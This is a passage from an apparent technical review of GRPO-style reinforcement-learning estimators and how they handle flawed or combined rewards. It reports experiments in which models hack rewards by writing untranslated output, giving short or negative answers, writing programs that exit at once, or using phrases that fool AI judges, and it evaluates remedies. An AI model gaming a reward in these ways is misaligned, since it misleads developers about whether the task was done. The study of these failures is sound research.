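CoRPO did slightly worse on the type of problem used for training and slightly better on the other type. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalization, but the differences are small, and the gain for the model trained on mathematics is only 0.2 points.

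Reinforcing a failed response can improve the policy, which is a good reply to critics who fault GRPO for doing so. With fresh samples, a response that earns −1 when the policy averages −1.5 has a positive true advantage, because making it more likely raises the expected reward. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the group-average estimate is unbiased in expectation over all groups, but they object that individual groups can overestimate an advantage, which they consider more harmful than underestimating it.

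One kind of failure can become more likely even when every failure gets a negative advantage. Suppose a policy earns −2 on 60% of its responses, −1 on 38% and 1 on the remaining 2%, so the average is −1.56. With one parameter per kind of response, the expected update to the parameter of the −1 failures is $0.38 \times (-1+1.56) = +0.21$, even if the baseline is fixed at zero. Each sampled −1 failure is made less likely, but the −2 failures are sampled more often and pushed down twice as strongly, so probability moves from them to the −1 failures. A developer who doesn't want this should give both kinds of failure the same reward.

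The threshold can still change training in practice. With stale samples and clipped updates, a baseline can change the expected update, and in small batches it changes which responses become more likely. CoRPO also switches between two baselines depending on the rewards in the group, including the reward of the response it is scoring. The share of responses using the fixed threshold fell from about 70% early in training to about 20% by the end. Any of these effects could explain the difference in test scores, so we cannot conclude from the scores that reinforcing partial failures caused it.

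### When several rewards share one score

Developers often add a reward for brevity, format or style to one for correctness. If one of them varies much more than the others, it determines most of the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that, for large groups, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

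where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the sum. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation does not change them, so GRPO with and without scaling has the same problem.

The MO-GRPO method standardizes each reward within the group before adding them up. When two rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

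Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score did not check the language of the output, so the model could raise it by not writing in Chinese. The table shows how often this happened before and after they added a large penalty for output in other languages. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the translations with those of the untrained model.

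| Method | Not Chinese (%) | Not Chinese, with penalty (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7 | 14.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 68.7 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 71.5 |
| GRPO without scaling | 70.7 | 1.2 | 28.3 | 69.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6 | 0.6 | 71.7 | 74.0 |

Correcting the reward removed nearly all of the hacking under every method. In English-to-Japanese translation, standardizing rewards with fixed means and standard deviations measured before training worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than standardizing within each group. The main problem was therefore the developers' choice of scale, and plain policy gradient on the same sum would also favor the more variable reward. Larger groups made GRPO's hacking worse in the Japanese task. Going from two responses to six raised readability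 from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64, as one might expect if less noisy updates optimize the same flawed objective more efficiently.

Giving rewards equal influence does not guarantee progress. In an instruction-following test where the reward model and a length target conflicted, MO-GRPO barely changed the Llama model, whose reward-model score went from 5.26 before training to 5.28 after. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when goals conflict.

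*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different loss of information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two 0-or-1 rewards, so each response can earn a total of 0, 1 or 2. Standardizing the totals gives the pair 0 and 1 the same advantages as the pair 0 and 2, although in the second pair one response has met both goals. GDPO instead standardizes each reward separately, so the second pair gets advantages twice as large as the first. It then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch to keep the updates at a stable size.

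Standardizing each reward separately still loses some distinctions between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example of three responses, where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two standardized rewards are opposites and cancel, so all three advantages are still zero, although Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would make them nonzero.

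Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, 30.2% with GRPO and 29.3% with GRPO without scaling. The output had the right format 80.7%, 76.3% and 0% of the time, respectively. The last result suggests that removing the scaling without adjusting the rewards is risky. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward had little influence on an unscaled sum. With scaling, the format reward gets full weight in any group whose responses are equally correct. The same effect reinforced the short guesses in the earlier example, but here it helped the model learn the required format.

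Separate standardization extends that effect to every reward, including those that barely vary. If readability scores in a group differ by only 0.002, GDPO and MO-GRPO give them as much influence as large differences in accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that separate standardization did not stop the model from optimizing the easier reward. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, both GDPO and GRPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO recovered better, ending at 29.4% on AIME against 23.1% for GRPO, but the model had scored 29.8% before this training, with much longer answers.

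### Comparing estimators on flawed rewards

*Multi-Reward Hacking* has the most direct comparison on rewards that researchers knew to be exploitable. Li and colleagues combined correctness with each of four other rewards. The two in mathematics favored answers under 200 tokens and negative answers. The two in programming favored programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds and programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the set could do. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. The three methods in the middle add the two rewards with equal weight.

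| Second reward | Qwen3 model | Correctness alone | GRPO | GRPO without scaling | MO-GRPO | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.7B | 48.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 45.3 |
| Short answer | 4B | 63.4 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 21.7 | 58.1 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 48.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 49.4 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 63.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 63.2 |
| Fast program | 1.7B | 32.5 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 35.5 |
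| Fast program | 4B | 59.3 | 35.0 | 39.1 | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Immediate exit | 1.7B | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 33.5 |
| Immediate exit | 4B | 59.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 58.5 |

All three estimators failed in every setting, and removing the scaling made no consistent difference. The translation experiment gave the same result, so scaling was not the main cause of hacking, at least on these rewards.

This happens because, with equal weights, an immediate exit always earns the second reward, while an honest program earns the first only if it passes all the tests. The exploit therefore has the higher expected reward unless the model always succeeds. In a simplified model with three possible actions, Li and colleagues show that exact policy gradient also converges to the exploit. A better test of the estimators would use a reward under which honest programs earn slightly more on average, and check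 whether scaling reverses the outcome, as it did for the short guesses.

The evidence here does not isolate the effect of the estimator. Neither the table above nor the translation experiment includes PPO or the leave-one-out method, and no experiment described here varies only the size of an exploit's reward gap or only its initial frequency. Earlier results on reward shaping include PPO and GRPO with flawed reward models, but on different base models, so the effect of the estimator cannot be separated from that of the base model.

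There is more theory for checkers that make random mistakes. As noted earlier for reward models that sometimes misjudge answers, such errors multiply the unscaled gradient by a factor $J$, which is 1 minus the false-positive and false-negative rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that scaling adds another effect, because the errors also change the standard deviation. With error rates of 10% each, $J$ is 0.8. On a prompt with $p = 0.1$, the checker's average reward is 0.18, and the scaled gradient falls to

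$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.18\times 0.82}} \approx 0.62$$

of its value with a perfect checker. At $p = 0.5$, it falls only to 0.8. False positives therefore remove some of the extra weight that scaling gives to hard prompts.

On a prompt that the model cannot solve, false positives contribute only noise. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the average squared advantage is 0.09 without scaling, about a third of its value on a prompt with $p = 0.5$. In large groups, scaling raises it to 1 on both prompts. This is a simple case of the noise amplification proved in *RAGEN-2*.

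*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that under group-normalized methods, the model learns if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. The analysis does not cover errors that a model can learn to trigger, and *Checking the Checkers* identifies the lack of a theory of such errors in group-relative training as the largest gap in the field. Label errors can also be more systematic than random flips. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that neither adaptive clipping nor dynamic sampling outperformed plain GRPO on a dataset with genuinely wrong labels.

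### Which remedies address which problem

No common remedy addresses all four problems, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Small gaps | Rare successes | No absolute standard | Several rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Weak when combined with scaling | Limits total drift | No | No |
| Cap on the size of advantages | No | Yes | No | Only for rarely earned rewards |
| Cap based on correctness | If the checker rejects the exploit | No | Yes | If the checker rejects the exploit |
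| Threshold in the baseline | No | No | For each sample, but not on average | No |
| Second reward only for correct answers | For the second reward | No | Yes, if all failures earn 0 | Yes |
| Better checker | Removes exploits it detects | Removes exploits it detects | If it grades failures properly | Does not fix the scale |

A KL penalty, the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, can limit an exploit that earns only slightly more reward than an honest answer. Suppose the reference model produces each half the time. Without scaling, a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ at the optimum, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. With $\beta = 0.01$, the exploit's share rises to only 55% for a gap of 0.002, but to nearly 100% for a gap of 0.2.

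Scaling removes this protection if the penalty is a separate term in the loss. If the exploit's share is $q$, the scaled push toward it is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ in large groups, which is at least 2 however small the gap. The penalty's opposing push is 0.01 times the change in log-odds, which is always smaller, so the share approaches 100% for both gaps. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before scaling would restore the balance at 55%, because both answers earn the same penalized reward at that share, but this makes the penalty's strength vary between prompts, as described earlier. Penalties also have limits without scaling. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a KL penalty alone can fail when a reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors.

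Capping advantages at 2 would reduce the advantage of the only success in a group of 16 from 3.87 to 2, whether that success is an exploit or an honest solution. The cap would not help with small reward gaps, where the advantages are often only ±1. PPO's clipping can't replace the cap because it limits the importance ratio, not the advantage.

The correctness-based cap of Niu and colleagues is more selective. It keeps the advantages of wrong answers from rising above a small limit. In the example with short guesses, it would prevent the guesses from getting an advantage of +1 when every answer is wrong. Unlike a fixed baseline, it changes the average update as well as individual ones. Because it depends on the checker, it does nothing against an exploit that the checker accepts as correct.

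*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related defense, which measures how much the reward model's parameters would have to change to reverse the sign of an advantage. An advantage that reverses easily is weak evidence that one response is better, so this measure directly addresses small reward gaps. The required change has an exact formula when advantages are unscaled, but with scaling the paper approximates it as the size of the advantage divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters. This approximation fails in a group of two, because the scaled advantages stay at ±1 as the gap changes and their gradient is therefore zero.

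When developers combine rewards, the most effective remedy in these experiments was to give the second reward only to correct answers. Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating. By default, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct answer that also meets the second goal earns 1. This method kept most or all of the accuracy achieved by training on correctness alone in all eight settings above, and it shortened mathematical answers by 33% to 44%. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving that reward only to correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, but more answers then exceeded the length limit.

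This works only if the developer knows which reward to trust. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the model least from its starting point. They reason that exploits require unusual behavior. This method picked the correctness reward in every setting they tested, but it could also pick a flawed reward that moves the model only slightly.

Better checkers remove the exploits themselves, as the language penalty did for translation, but a checker that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers does not always lead to better training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one much more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, retraining an AI judge on phrases known to fool it prevented all eight collapses that false approvals had caused, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75%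 to 31% of the time.
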